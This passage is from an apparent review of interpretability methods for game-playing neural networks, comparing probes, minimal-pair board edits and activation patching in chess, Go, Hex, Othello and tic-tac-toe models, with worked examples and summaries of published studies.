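So a third of the raw effect would have occurred anyway. Removal divides White's odds of winning by about 2.85 and the control edit divides them by about 1.42, so losing the pin accounts for roughly another factor of two. If both edits start from the same board, the starting probabilities cancel and $D$ is the difference between the two edited boards.

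The outputs of some value heads must be converted first. If the head gives a single output $v$ between −1 and 1, the natural conversion is $p = (v+1)/2$. If it gives separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, the experimenter can count a draw as half a win, but must decide this before looking at the results.

Logits also make the comparison with the reference engine easier. Engines usually score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Spinnato converts a score $s$ to a win probability using a formula from the chess site Lichess:

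$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.00368$$

The logit of $p$ is then $\beta s$, so a difference of 0.70 corresponds to about 190 centipawns. If removing the pin lowers the reference engine's evaluation of White's position by far more or far less than this, the network is misjudging the position in some way. The conversion is only a convention, and engines can differ on the effect of an edit, so small discrepancies are weak evidence of misjudgment.

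Positions that are nearly won or lost are poorly suited to this estimate. Raising the win probability from 0.990 to 0.999 changes the logit by 2.3, more than three times the effect in the example, but makes almost no practical difference. Press and Golubev chose starting positions where the best move was worth 75 to 125 centipawns, or roughly a 57 to 61% chance of winning. A similar range would suit a test of the value head, because the probability has room to rise or fall.

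The subtraction assumes that the side effects of removal are as large as the effect of the control edit. No single control can guarantee this. For example, moving a king to e7 may expose it to threats that don't exist on f8. It is better to make several control edits for each removal and report how much their effects vary. If the control effects range from −0.9 to +0.2, a removal effect that differs from their average by −0.70 isn't very convincing.

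### Illegal boards, unnatural boards and missing history

Some edits produce positions that can't occur under the rules. In the invented position, deleting the pinned knight would leave Black's king in check with White to move. In one of Spinnato's examples, a white bishop on f3 pins Black's queen on b7 to the king on a8. Deleting the queen is the direct way to remove this pin, but it would also leave Black's king in check with White to move.

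Spinnato never deletes a king, since engines can't evaluate a board without one. When deleting other pieces makes a board illegal, he switches the side to move, and if the board is still illegal, he gives it a win probability of 0.5. This is reasonable for his purpose of averaging each piece's contribution over as many as 10,000 edited boards. He warns that the result is not the change that deleting the piece from the original position would cause.

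Neither repair is suitable for a minimal pair. Switching the side to move makes the policy head score the other player's moves, so its logits for the two boards are no longer comparable. A value of 0.5 that the experimenter filled in isn't an output of the network. It is better to discard the pair or find another edit.

A legal board may still be unlike any in the training games. The probes that Lomasov and colleagues trained on standard chess lost accuracy on Chess960 positions, so an unusual arrangement of pieces may be enough to change a probe's output. The output heads may be just as sensitive. Control edits account for this only if they produce equally strange boards. The experimenter can check this roughly by testing whether strong players, or a classifier trained on real games, can tell the two kinds of edited board apart.

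Another possible solution is to use near misses, as Press and Golubev do. They reach both boards by legal moves from a shared position, so each board has a real history. However, the boards usually differ in more places than a deliberate edit would change, and the experimenter has less control over the differences.

When a network also takes earlier boards as input, the edited position may be given a history made by repeating a single board. The original should then be run with a repeated history too, so that the two inputs differ only by the edit. Language models trained on game records, such as Karvonen's, take a list of moves, so there is no board to edit. A minimal pair for them has to be two games that reach the two positions, and those games may differ in many moves.

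### The Hex study

Lovering and colleagues ran their probes and their behavioural tests on different boards. The agent played on a 9 × 9 board, using an eight-layer network with 512 neurons per layer and a search of 64 nodes. They report that it won 92.2% of its games as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to this size. Black moves first and can't lose with perfect play, so the agent made at least one mistake in every game it lost.

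They studied nine concepts. Seven favour the player who owns them: the bridge, three larger connecting patterns, connections to an edge, and two kinds of ladder. The other two are dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and captured cells, which are empty cells that one player effectively owns. A player should avoid filling either kind.

For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training a probe and 500 for testing it. To make a board with the concept, they placed its pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy stones. To make a board without it, they kept the same numbers of stones but scattered the ones in the pattern, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting stones. As a baseline, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which preserved the information but destroyed the geometry of Hex, and trained new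 probes on the result.

The probes clearly beat this baseline for most concepts. They did best when the pattern was connected to its owner's edges, so that using it would win the game at once. The two ladder patterns were so easy to detect that the baseline did well too, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and can take fewer forms. Dead and captured cells were harder to detect than the other concepts.

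The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept and were repeated with three random seeds. For the seven favourable concepts, a wrong reply lost the game. The tests needed these forced positions because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position where Black had a guaranteed win through three bridges, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Most of the available moves had nearly equal values, above 0.98. When Lovering and colleagues left out the opponent's connections, so that a slow reply no longer lost, the agent passed the tests less often. An unforced test can therefore make a concept look unused when the agent merely had several ways to win.

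The agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training, and it passed the bridge tests reliably from about 60% of the way through. The logit of the correct move started to rise earlier. This is a good reason to record logits in a minimal-pair test, since a concept may affect them before its effect is strong enough to change the chosen move.

To pass the test for dead and captured cells, the agent had to avoid filling them for the rest of a game against itself. It still failed 25% of these tests at the end of training. The test can't show whether the agent recognises these cells poorly or recognises them but fills them anyway because a wasted move does no harm once the game is won.

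Lovering and colleagues found that performance on the behavioural tests generally started to improve before probe accuracy did, counting a rise of 5% over the starting level as an improvement. They think the search found the concepts first and the network learned them later, when it trained on the search's moves. That makes the early behavioural gains weak evidence about the network itself.

Lovering and colleagues used the boards without a concept only with the probes, and they acknowledge that they don't show whether an agent that fails to recognise a concept on a particular board therefore fails to use it there. Their two kinds of evidence agree about most concepts on average, but they could also agree if recognition and use improved separately as the agent got stronger.

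It would be fairly easy to turn the forced boards into minimal pairs. On a board where Black's bridge completes a winning chain and White is to move, the experimenter can move a stray white stone into one of the bridge's two empty cells. The number of stones stays the same, but White can now fill the other cell, cut the chain and win. The value head should change from a win for Black to a win for White, and the policy head's logit for the cutting move should rise. As a control, the experimenter can move the same stone to a cell that doesn't affect the result. An exact solver can confirm that both edits had the intended effect.

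### What the four outcomes allow one to conclude

Running the probe and the output heads on the same pairs has four possible results. Here, "changes" means moves in the predicted direction by more than under control edits.

| Probe's reading | Output heads | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change | The structure affects both the readable activations and the output. The network may be using the representation that the probe found, but the test doesn't establish this. |
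| Changes | Don't change | The network registers the structure, but its total effect on this output is too small to detect in these positions. |
| Doesn't change | Change | The structure affects the output through activations that this probe doesn't read. |
| Doesn't change | Don't change | There is no evidence that the network registers the structure. |

The second result would reveal a concept that the network recognises but doesn't use. It is convincing only if the concept should have mattered, so the edit must have changed the position's value or best move according to the reference engine. Even then, opposite effects inside the network may have cancelled out.

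The third result may mean only that the probe was too simple or was applied to the wrong layer. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) avoids training a probe by feeding the intermediate activations of Leela's 64 squares through the network's own policy head. Doing this for both boards of a pair would show the layer at which the policy outputs begin to differ, though the policy head was built to use the final layer and may give misleading outputs for earlier ones.

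The engine check also matters for the fourth result, where neither the probe nor the output heads responded. If the edit changed the position's true value by two pawns, the network probably has a blind spot. If the edit changed nothing important, the test was uninformative.

### A network that responds without using what it recognises

The first result in the table is the most tempting to over-interpret, and a small network shows why. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each be 1 if a white rook is on e1, a black knight is on e5 and the black king is on e8, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the file is empty. The network has two internal units and one output:

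$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$$

$$q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$y = 0\cdot r + 1\cdot q$$

The unit $r$ is 1 when there is a pin and 0 otherwise, so a probe can read the concept perfectly. The unit $q$ is 1 whenever the rook attacks the knight, with or without the king behind it.

Deleting the rook changes both units from 1 to 0 and lowers the output by 1. A control edit elsewhere on the board changes nothing, so the estimate $D$ (here the difference in $y$) is −1. The probe and the output both change as predicted, even though $r$ has zero weight in the output.

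In this case another removal reveals the problem. If the king moves to f8, $r$ falls to 0 but $q$ stays at 1, and the output doesn't change, so the network was responding to the attack on the knight.

But no collection of removals can show, in general, which representation a network uses. If $q$ is instead an exact copy of the pin unit, then $q = r$ on every board. A network whose output is $y = r$ and one whose output is $y = q$ will then give the same probe reading and the same output on every board, although only the first uses $r$. No experiment that relies on boards, probe readings and outputs can distinguish them, however many pairs it includes and however good its controls are. Removal does correctly show that the pin affects the output in both networks.

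Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found something similar in trained chess models. They trained 24 language models on game records and used a linear probe to read the board from each model's last layer. If a model relies on the board the probe reads, it should make more illegal moves when that reading is wrong. So they had an opponent choose legal moves to maximise the probe's error.

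This opponent provoked an illegal move less often than one that played random legal moves, against all 12 models trained on random games. For the model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token, its success rate was 54.1%, compared with 67.3% for the random opponent. An opponent that looked directly for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply succeeded in 97.2% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes read had no causal role in most of their models. The evidence is indirect, because the opponents also led the models into different kinds of position. Karvonen's interventions supported the opposite conclusion for his models, so whether the board has a causal role may depend on how a model was trained or how it was tested.

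### Why not intervene on the activations directly?

Defenders of structure removal can accept all this and still prefer their method to editing activations, because the encoder computes every activation in their experiment from a board. That is no longer true once an experimenter subtracts a probe's direction.

Researchers who remove the structure from the input also don't have to guess where the network stores the concept. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) shows how such a guess can go wrong in models trained on variants of a board game and on Rayworld, a simulated environment containing discs. Probes could read the state of the simulation in every variant, and a small neural network used as a probe achieved a skill score of at least 0.88. Yet across all the continuous variants of Rayworld, edits derived from the probes failed to change the models' predictions correctly,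 while another method of editing the same models succeeded. A researcher who tried only the probe-derived edits might have concluded that the models didn't use the state. Removing something from the input avoids this mistake because the encoder changes whatever activations normally depend on it.

This reply supports only the claim that the structure affects the output, because the encoder also changes everything else that normally depends on the edited piece. Watching the outputs is enough for someone who wants to know whether a chess network will respond to a pin in play. But monitoring the network by reading its activations requires knowing that those activations affect its output.

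### Probes and outputs on the same boards

Some recent experiments measure both recognition and output in chess networks, but they don't compare matched positions with and without the structure. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* changes a pin direction inside a transformer but leaves the pin on the board. Litman studies knight forks in a small Maia 3 network in *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*.

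*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison, using Maia-2, a network that takes the players' ratings as part of its input. The researchers collected more than a million positions where the network predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones. They could then change the rating without changing the board, and compare the probes' readings with the policy head's output.

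Probes for 172 concepts, including threats, control of squares and tactical patterns, averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first of the network's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating levels, and probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. But the network's accuracy at choosing the best move rose from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999.

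This resembles the third row of the table, because the output changes and the probe's reading doesn't, although here the edit is to the rating rather than a structure. One explanation is that the network has the same information at every rating but uses it differently. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the policy head, which contains 8.2% of the network's parameters, to choose the best move. Its accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. The encoder's activations at low ratings therefore contained enough information to find most of the best moves, even though the original policy head rarely chose them.

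Jiao and colleagues do not conclude that the original policy head is where the network adapts to ratings. The rating enters in the transformer blocks, and the policy head doesn't receive it separately. Even if the retrained policy head finds a move, this doesn't show that the network contains and normally uses a representation of the relevant threat, because the head might find the move from other features.

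A second experiment amplified internal features associated with the relevant concepts. This raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features, and barely changed the probes' accuracy. This is better evidence that concept-related features can influence the move, but it only shows their effect when they are made unusually strong.

To add the missing comparison, an experimenter could take a position with a threat, remove the threat, and run both boards through Maia-2 at a low and a high rating, with control edits at each. If the network uses the threat only at high ratings, removing it should change the probe's reading by about the same amount at both ratings, but should reduce the policy head's preference for the defensive move much more at the high rating. If the preference falls equally at both ratings, the network already uses the threat at low ratings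 and something else must explain its blunders.

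## The case for swapping internal activations between the two boards

Activation patching can distinguish a network whose output depends on the pin unit $r$ from one whose output depends on an exact copy of $r$. Removing the pin from the board can't do this. The experimenter runs the network on the intact board, replacing only the value of $r$ with the one it had on the board without the pin. The output falls in the first network and doesn't change in the second.

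Supporters of patching argue that this kind of experiment is needed to show that a structure affects play *through* a representation. In the toy evaluation $y = ar + cq + bm$, inserting the value of $r$ from the board without the fork isolates the term $a\,\Delta r$. Here $\Delta r$ is produced by a real change to the board, and $a$ is the network's response to it, so one experiment tests both whether the fork changes the representation and whether that change affects play. Karvonen's edits to his chess language model also measured the network's response, but to a change derived from a probe rather than from a second board.

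### Patching a pinned knight

Take the invented position in which White can win the pinned knight on e5 by playing f2–f4, and pair it with the board where Black's king stands on f8 and there is no pin. A chess transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each square, so an experimenter can ask how much of the pin's effect passes through the activations for e5:

1. Run the network on the board without the pin and save its activations.
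2. Run it on the intact board and record the output, here the logit of f2–f4 relative to the average of White's other moves.
3. Run it on the intact board again, but at one chosen layer overwrite the activations for e5 with the saved ones.
4. Let the later layers and the output heads continue from this mixture, and record the new output.
5. Repeat with other squares and layers, to have something to compare e5 with.

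The share of the effect that the patched activations carry is

$$\text{share} = \frac{y_{\text{intact}} - y_{\text{patched}}}{y_{\text{intact}} - y_{\text{removed}}}$$

Suppose the output is 2.0 logits on the intact board, −1.0 on the board without the pin, and 0.5 on the intact board with the patch. Then

$$\text{share} = \frac{2.0 - 0.5}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{1.5}{3.0} = 0.5$$

Removing the pin lowers the move's logit by 3.0, and changing only the activation at e5 lowers it by 1.5, so half of the effect passes through e5 at that layer.

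The share becomes unstable when its denominator, the effect of removal, is small. If removal lowers the output by 0.1 and the patch lowers it by 0.15, the share is 150%, which means very little. It is safer to average the numerator and the denominator separately over many pairs before dividing. The share is negative if the patch and removal move the output in opposite directions.

Replacing the activations of all 64 squares at one layer gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from the other board, so the share is 1 no matter what the network has learned. A large share is therefore informative only when the patch is small and other patches of the same size produce much smaller shares.

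A patch also transfers every other difference between the two boards that reaches the patched activations. Here the activations for e5 might reflect Black's lost right to castle as well as the pin. Conversely, the method can't detect the role of anything the boards share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that register that the answer should be a country. In the chess pair, an attention head that tracks the rook on e1 could be essential for recognising the pin, yet patching it could have no effect because the rook is on e1 on both boards.

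### Two directions, and what they say about necessity and sufficiency

The experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction by running the network on the board without the pin and inserting activations from the intact board. The share restored is then $(y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{removed}})/(y_{\text{intact}} - y_{\text{removed}})$.

If swapping in activations from the board without the pin removes the preference for f2–f4, the original activations were necessary to maintain it. If swapping in activations from the intact board brings the preference back, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure noising and the second denoising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

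A small example shows how much they can differ. Two components, A and B, both equal 1 when the pin is on the board and 0 when it isn't. The table gives A's share under three ways of combining A and B.

| How the output combines A and B | A from the removed board, inserted into the intact run | A from the intact board, inserted into the removed run |
|---|---|---|
| Their average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The smaller of the two (A and B) | 1 | 0 |
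| The larger of the two (A or B) | 0 | 1 |

B would get the same scores as A, so in the second row each component's share is 100% when the experimenter patches into the intact run and 0% when patching the other way. Shares measured one component at a time don't have to add up to 100%, and an experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss both components.

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are easy to take too literally, because the rest of the network keeps running when a component is patched. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score text, uses "alone" too loosely when it recommends denoising for finding "which components alone flip the call". As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, activations from a late layer already contain the results of all the earlier layers on the intact board. If restoring e5 at layer 10 brings back the preference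 for f2–f4, the network may have recognised the pin in layers 1 to 9, on other squares. The patch shows only that enough of the result had reached e5 by layer 10.

### Backup components

Researchers have found attention heads in language models that do little in normal operation but take over when another head fails. This resembles the third row of the table, because either head is enough to produce the output. Patching the main head therefore makes it look less important than it is.

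Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a component normally supplies 1.5 of the 3.0 logits in the pin example and backups restore 70% of that, the patch lowers the output by only 0.45, which makes the measured share 0.15 instead of 0.5. It isn't known whether chess networks compensate to the same degree, but a small share is only weak evidence that a network ignores a representation.

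One remedy is to hold the suspected backups at the values they had in the ordinary run on the intact board. They then can't respond to the patch, so the full 1.5 logits should disappear. Another is to patch the main component and its backups together. Patching in the opposite direction also helps, since inserting the activations of either the main component or its backups into the run on the board without the pin should restore some of the preference.

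Path patching gives finer control by letting a change reach only one chosen later component, while everything else receives the original activations. It can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B uses A's activations to strengthen or dampen the result.

Which number to report depends on the question. The low share of 0.15 is correct for predicting what would happen if the representation failed, but misleading about how the network normally arrives at f2–f4, because the backups weren't contributing to that move until the experimenter intervened.

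### Mixtures that no board produces

The activations in a patched run come from two boards. After the patch, the activations at e5 may indicate that the knight is free to move, while those at e1 and e8 still indicate a rook and a king on the same open file. No legal position produces that combination, so the network's response may be unrelated to how it normally plays.

A toy network shows how this can produce a false positive. Let $p$ be 1 if the activations for e5 mark the knight as pinned, and let $l$ be 1 if the activations for other squares register the rook, knight and king in line. On every real board $p = l$. Suppose the output is

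$$y = l - \mathrm{ReLU}(l - p)$$

The second term is zero on every real board, so the output always equals $l$ there. Patching in $p$ from the board without the pin gives $l = 1$ and $p = 0$. The second term becomes 1, the output falls to 0, and the share is 1, as if the whole effect normally passed through $p$.

One could reasonably reply that $p$ was necessary all along, because the formula is just another way of writing "the smaller of $l$ and $p$". Real boards can't settle this, because the two never disagree on them. The answer depends on whether a claim about use covers states that the network never enters, and for explaining actual play it probably shouldn't.

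*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the range that the network naturally produces. This is harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it sometimes changes the result.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built false routes into four language models to find out how to tell these cases apart. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions switched the routes on. Liu and Chen could then turn them off to see which interventions had relied on them to produce the expected answer.

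Distrusting inserted states that lie far from natural ones did not work as a safeguard on a task about gendered pronouns. The usual measure, distance to the nearest natural state, did worse than chance in all four models at identifying interventions that succeeded through a false route. Those interventions were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified the false successes well when individual units had left their normal range, with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version recovered part of the drop, but Liu and Chen regard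 this case as unsolved.

Tests found few signs of false routes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task. The method used there searches for a direction that produces the desired answer while avoiding the directions most likely to be the real ones, so it can find a false route that produces the same answer. Copying activations from a real board involves no search and should be less prone to this problem, although nobody seems to have run the same check on a chess or Go network.

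Replacing a whole layer produces a natural state but doesn't show which representation matters. Replacing only one square's activations, or one direction within them, is much more specific, but it mixes activations from the two boards into a less natural state.

### Leela and the square of a future move

The best-known patching experiment on a chess network was about look-ahead, not forks or pins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether Leela's policy network, run without search, represents moves it would play later.

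To find positions that can't be solved at a glance, they filtered puzzles with a much weaker network, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

The weaker network also helped them choose the altered boards. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes: adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It discarded illegal positions and kept a change only if it passed three tests:

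- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%.
- The weaker network's log-odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2.
- Leela's value head could not rate the altered position much better for the player to move, since the original move might then look worse only because a far better one had appeared.

Among the changes that passed, the program chose the one that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least. An enemy pawn that attacks g6 would spoil the knight move for an obvious reason, so the weaker network's probabilities would change too. The selected changes spoil the move for reasons that only the stronger network detects. Choosing changes this way limits side effects without first defining a concept.

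Another difficulty was that Leela's input includes earlier boards, which in some positions changed its output a great deal. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to play from the current board alone, and they report that it remained as strong.

They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the intact board, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the square that differed between the boards mattered most. In the middle layers, it was the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example. In the late layers, it was the landing square of the player's first move, g6, which the policy head uses to compute that move's logit.

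At layer 10, patching the landing square of the future move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues made a demanding comparison by taking the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the three just mentioned. That effect averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues don't report what share of the effect the future move's square accounted for, but their selection rules limit it. Leela gave the correct move a probability of at least 50% on the intact board and less than 10% on the altered one, so the total fall in log-odds was at least 2.2 in every pair. The future move's square therefore accounted for at most about 86% of the average effect at layer 10, and probably much less, because the fall must have exceeded 2.2 in many pairs.

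The patch shows that something on h4 mattered, but it can't show that this was a representation of the rook's future move. Two other results make that interpretation more plausible. A probe identified the landing square of the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. One attention head in layer 12 also often moves information from the future move's square to the immediate move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight between those two squares lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

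The findings hold most strongly in the 83% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the remaining puzzles the effects were weaker, and for the attention head in layer 12 the comparison reversed, so that removing the other 4,095 weights had the larger effect. Jenner and colleagues patched in only one direction. They tested whether the information on h4 was necessary, but not whether it could restore the correct move on an altered board.

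The larger limitation for a test of concepts is that each altered board removes whatever made its particular tactic work, which can differ from board to board. A test of forks could use the same procedure but accept only changes that break a fork.

### Ladder breakers in Leela Zero

Patching experiments on Leela Zero, an open-source Go network modelled on AlphaGo Zero, come closer to a minimal-pair test of a named concept. They used 50 pairs of boards in which a ladder had begun and it was the attacker's turn. Only one board in each pair had a ladder breaker, a defending stone in the ladder's path.

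On average, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The experimenters then ran the network on the board without a breaker and inserted activations from the board with one. They measured the effect as a share of the whole difference in log-probability, using the formula above.

Leela Zero has 40 residual blocks, and each outputs 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the effect of a real breaker. That takes the typical probability of the ladder move from about 40% to under 6%. Patching the next most influential channel in the same way produced 15.7% of the effect.

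The patch replaces only 1,805 numbers, yet it produces much of the effect. Patches of the same size in other channels usually do little. The judgement also forms about as early as it can. Each block can move information at most two points in any direction, so in one of the example positions the breaker can't affect the ladder move until at least four blocks have run. The channel's values on the two boards were clearly different by then.

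Yet channel 118 seems to register a stone in a place where it *would* break a ladder, whether or not there is one. When the experimenters moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel barely changed, although the policy head's output changed completely. The channel therefore doesn't represent whether a ladder works, and some other part of the network must register the ladder itself and combine that with the channel's information about the stone.

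Without that extra board, it would have been easy to mistake the channel for a ladder detector. The patching result was correct, but the pairs varied only the breaker, so patching could show only which parts of the network carried information about the breaker. A full test of the ladder concept also needs pairs in which the distant breaker stone stays in place and the ladder is removed.

Channel 118 is also specific to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Leela Zero is not built to treat rotated Go positions as equivalent, and the other three directions appear to have similar channels. An experiment that mixed the four directions would therefore give channel 118 a much lower share.

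How the channel comes to hold this information is more complicated. The researchers identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form it, but these accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

### Editing the board inside an Othello network

In Othello, players place discs to trap lines of enemy discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. It never receives a board, so it has to build any internal board it keeps from the moves. Li's team found that a nonlinear probe could read the colour of the disc on each square, and in 2023 they made the first edits to this internal board to see whether the predicted moves changed to match.

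Later work showed that the network represents the board in a simpler format. A linear probe does badly at labelling discs as black or white, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got about 75% accuracy with those labels at every layer. When they relabelled the discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 90.8% after the first layer and 99.5% in the last three. With only a linear probe and the black and white labels, a researcher would have concluded that the network represented the board imprecisely.

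To test whether OthelloGPT uses this board, Hazineh and colleagues took a game and chose two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. They ran the network on the game with the second move and changed its activations at a single layer so that the probe would read the board that follows the first move. If the network relies on that representation, its predictions should change to those it makes after the first move. They measured the similarity between the logits from the edited run and those from the first move over 50 games.

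The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no apparent effect on the next move, even though the probe was most accurate there. So a readable board in layer 8 is weaker evidence that the network uses the board than a readable one in layer 5.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network completes its board in the middle layers and uses it there. The last layers would then hold only a leftover copy. They also trained a one-layer version, whose activations contain a readable board but whose predictions didn't respond properly to edits. They take this to mean that shallow networks don't use the board. But both failures may have a simpler cause. Working out legal moves from a board takes computation, and an edit made just before or after the last layer leaves the network at most one layer in which to do it.

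Late in the game there are fewer moves to choose from, and Hazineh and colleagues think the network may then fall back on statistical patterns in the move list. Their edits can't confirm this guess. They wrote the new board into the activations by approximately inverting the probe, rather than copying activations from a real run, so an edit could also fail because the inversion produced something the later layers couldn't use. Their design allows a check, because the network can also run on the game with the first move, and an experimenter can copy those activations across at the same layer. If the copied activations changed the predictions late in the game and the probe-based edit didn't, the problem would be either the edit or a part of the state that the probe doesn't capture.

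The newest work on OthelloGPT leaves this question open. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) show that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves, and can tell whether an illegal move is onto an occupied square, traps nothing or is out of turn. They also detect illegal moves, without any labels, from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. This detector has an AUC of about 0.68, or 0.75 when the activations are first transformed by a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits them into many rarely active features). These results are only about recognition, because Cao and colleagues didn't edit the board state. They leave to future work whether pushing the activations towards a rule violation makes the network play an illegal move.

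### One hundred pairs of tic-tac-toe boards

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, combine patching with matched boards, though in small language models that they trained to play tic-tac-toe. They built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board has exactly one best move, which is different from the best move on the other board. Tic-tac-toe is solved, so the best moves are known with certainty.

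They ran the model on one board of each pair and, at a single layer, replaced its activations at the position in the text where the answer begins with those from the run on the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs. Without the swap, the model chose that move in 10 pairs and its own board's best move in 72. If it does about as well on the other boards, their activations can supply the right move in only about 72 pairs, so 66 is close to the most one could expect.

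When the replacement activations came from an unrelated board, the figure was 12, though it isn't entirely clear what this number counts. In the main text, the unrelated board "moves the prediction" in 12 cases, but in the appendix the patch transfers that board's own move in 12 cases. On the first reading, the control is straightforward, because inserting an arbitrary state rarely changes the answer. The second reading is more puzzling, because if the activations at layer 25 contained the finished decision, an unrelated board should pass on its move about as often as a matched one. A figure of 12 would then be evidence that the last three layers still depend heavily on the rest of the text, which describes the original board, and that the patch works mainly when the two boards nearly agree.

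The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. Nagar and Tan conclude that the decision is located in the late layers. That conclusion is fair for the position they patched, but they didn't replace the activations at the earlier words that describe the board. Information about a threat could remain at those words through the middle layers and reach the answer position only around layer 25. Patching the words that describe the relocated piece, layer by layer, would show whether it does.

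The 66 flips also don't show that the model uses a concept such as a fork or a threat that it must block. The patch replaces the whole state at the answer position, including any move the model has already chosen. Training on the game raised the model's accuracy at choosing the best move from 8% to over 70%, but probes in a middle layer could barely identify the strategic situation either before training (AUC 0.69) or afterwards (0.68), so they didn't detect whatever improved the model's play. A test of the fork itself would need pairs in which only one board has a fork, and a patch small enough to change the fork's representation without also copying the chosen move.

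## What exactly an edit removes, in the knight-fork experiments

A knight fork attacks two pieces at once, so removing one of them from the board ends the fork. But the edit may leave much of the network's calculation unchanged. For example, if a network scores a knight move by adding one bonus for giving check and another for attacking the queen, deleting the queen removes the second bonus and leaves the first.

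David Litman examined this in Maia-3, the latest Maia network, in three posts on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The posts are independent work without peer review. They cover only the 5-million-parameter version, which has eight layers with eight attention heads each. Litman numbers both from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth layer. In the first two posts, Litman set the network to imitate players rated 2700.

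### Four versions of one knight move

Litman collected forks from public games on the chess site Lichess. He kept only knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, capture nothing and leave the knight safe from immediate capture. Such a move nearly always wins the queen, because the opponent has to answer the check first.

To find where in the network the move's logit rises, he fed intermediate activations through the network's own policy head, a technique called the logit lens. He did this at 18 points: at the input, after the attention step and again after the next step in each layer, and at the end of the encoder. For each of 500 forks, he recorded the first point at which the move's logit passed +2.5. In about 92% of the forks, that point was directly after the attention step in layer 5.

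It makes sense that the jump comes at an attention step, because only attention moves information between squares. Maia-3's policy head computes a move's logit from the activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so information about the enemy king and queen has to reach those squares before it can affect the logit.

Litman then edited the boards and followed the same knight move on each version.

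| Board | What the knight move does | Logit first passes +2.5 after layer-5 attention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gives check and attacks the queen | 92% |
| Queen deleted | Gives check | 70% |
| King relocated | Attacks the queen | 32% |
| Both edits | Neither | 6% |

In the table, the check raises the share by 64 percentage points when the queen isn't attacked and by 60 when it is. Attacking the queen raises the share by 26 points without the check and by 22 with it. The check therefore accounts for most of the concentration at layer 5, and deleting the queen leaves most of it in place.

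For comparison, Litman also tracked the network's second-best move on the original boards. Only about 18% of these moves passed the threshold at the same point, so layer 5 isn't simply where all good moves become readable.

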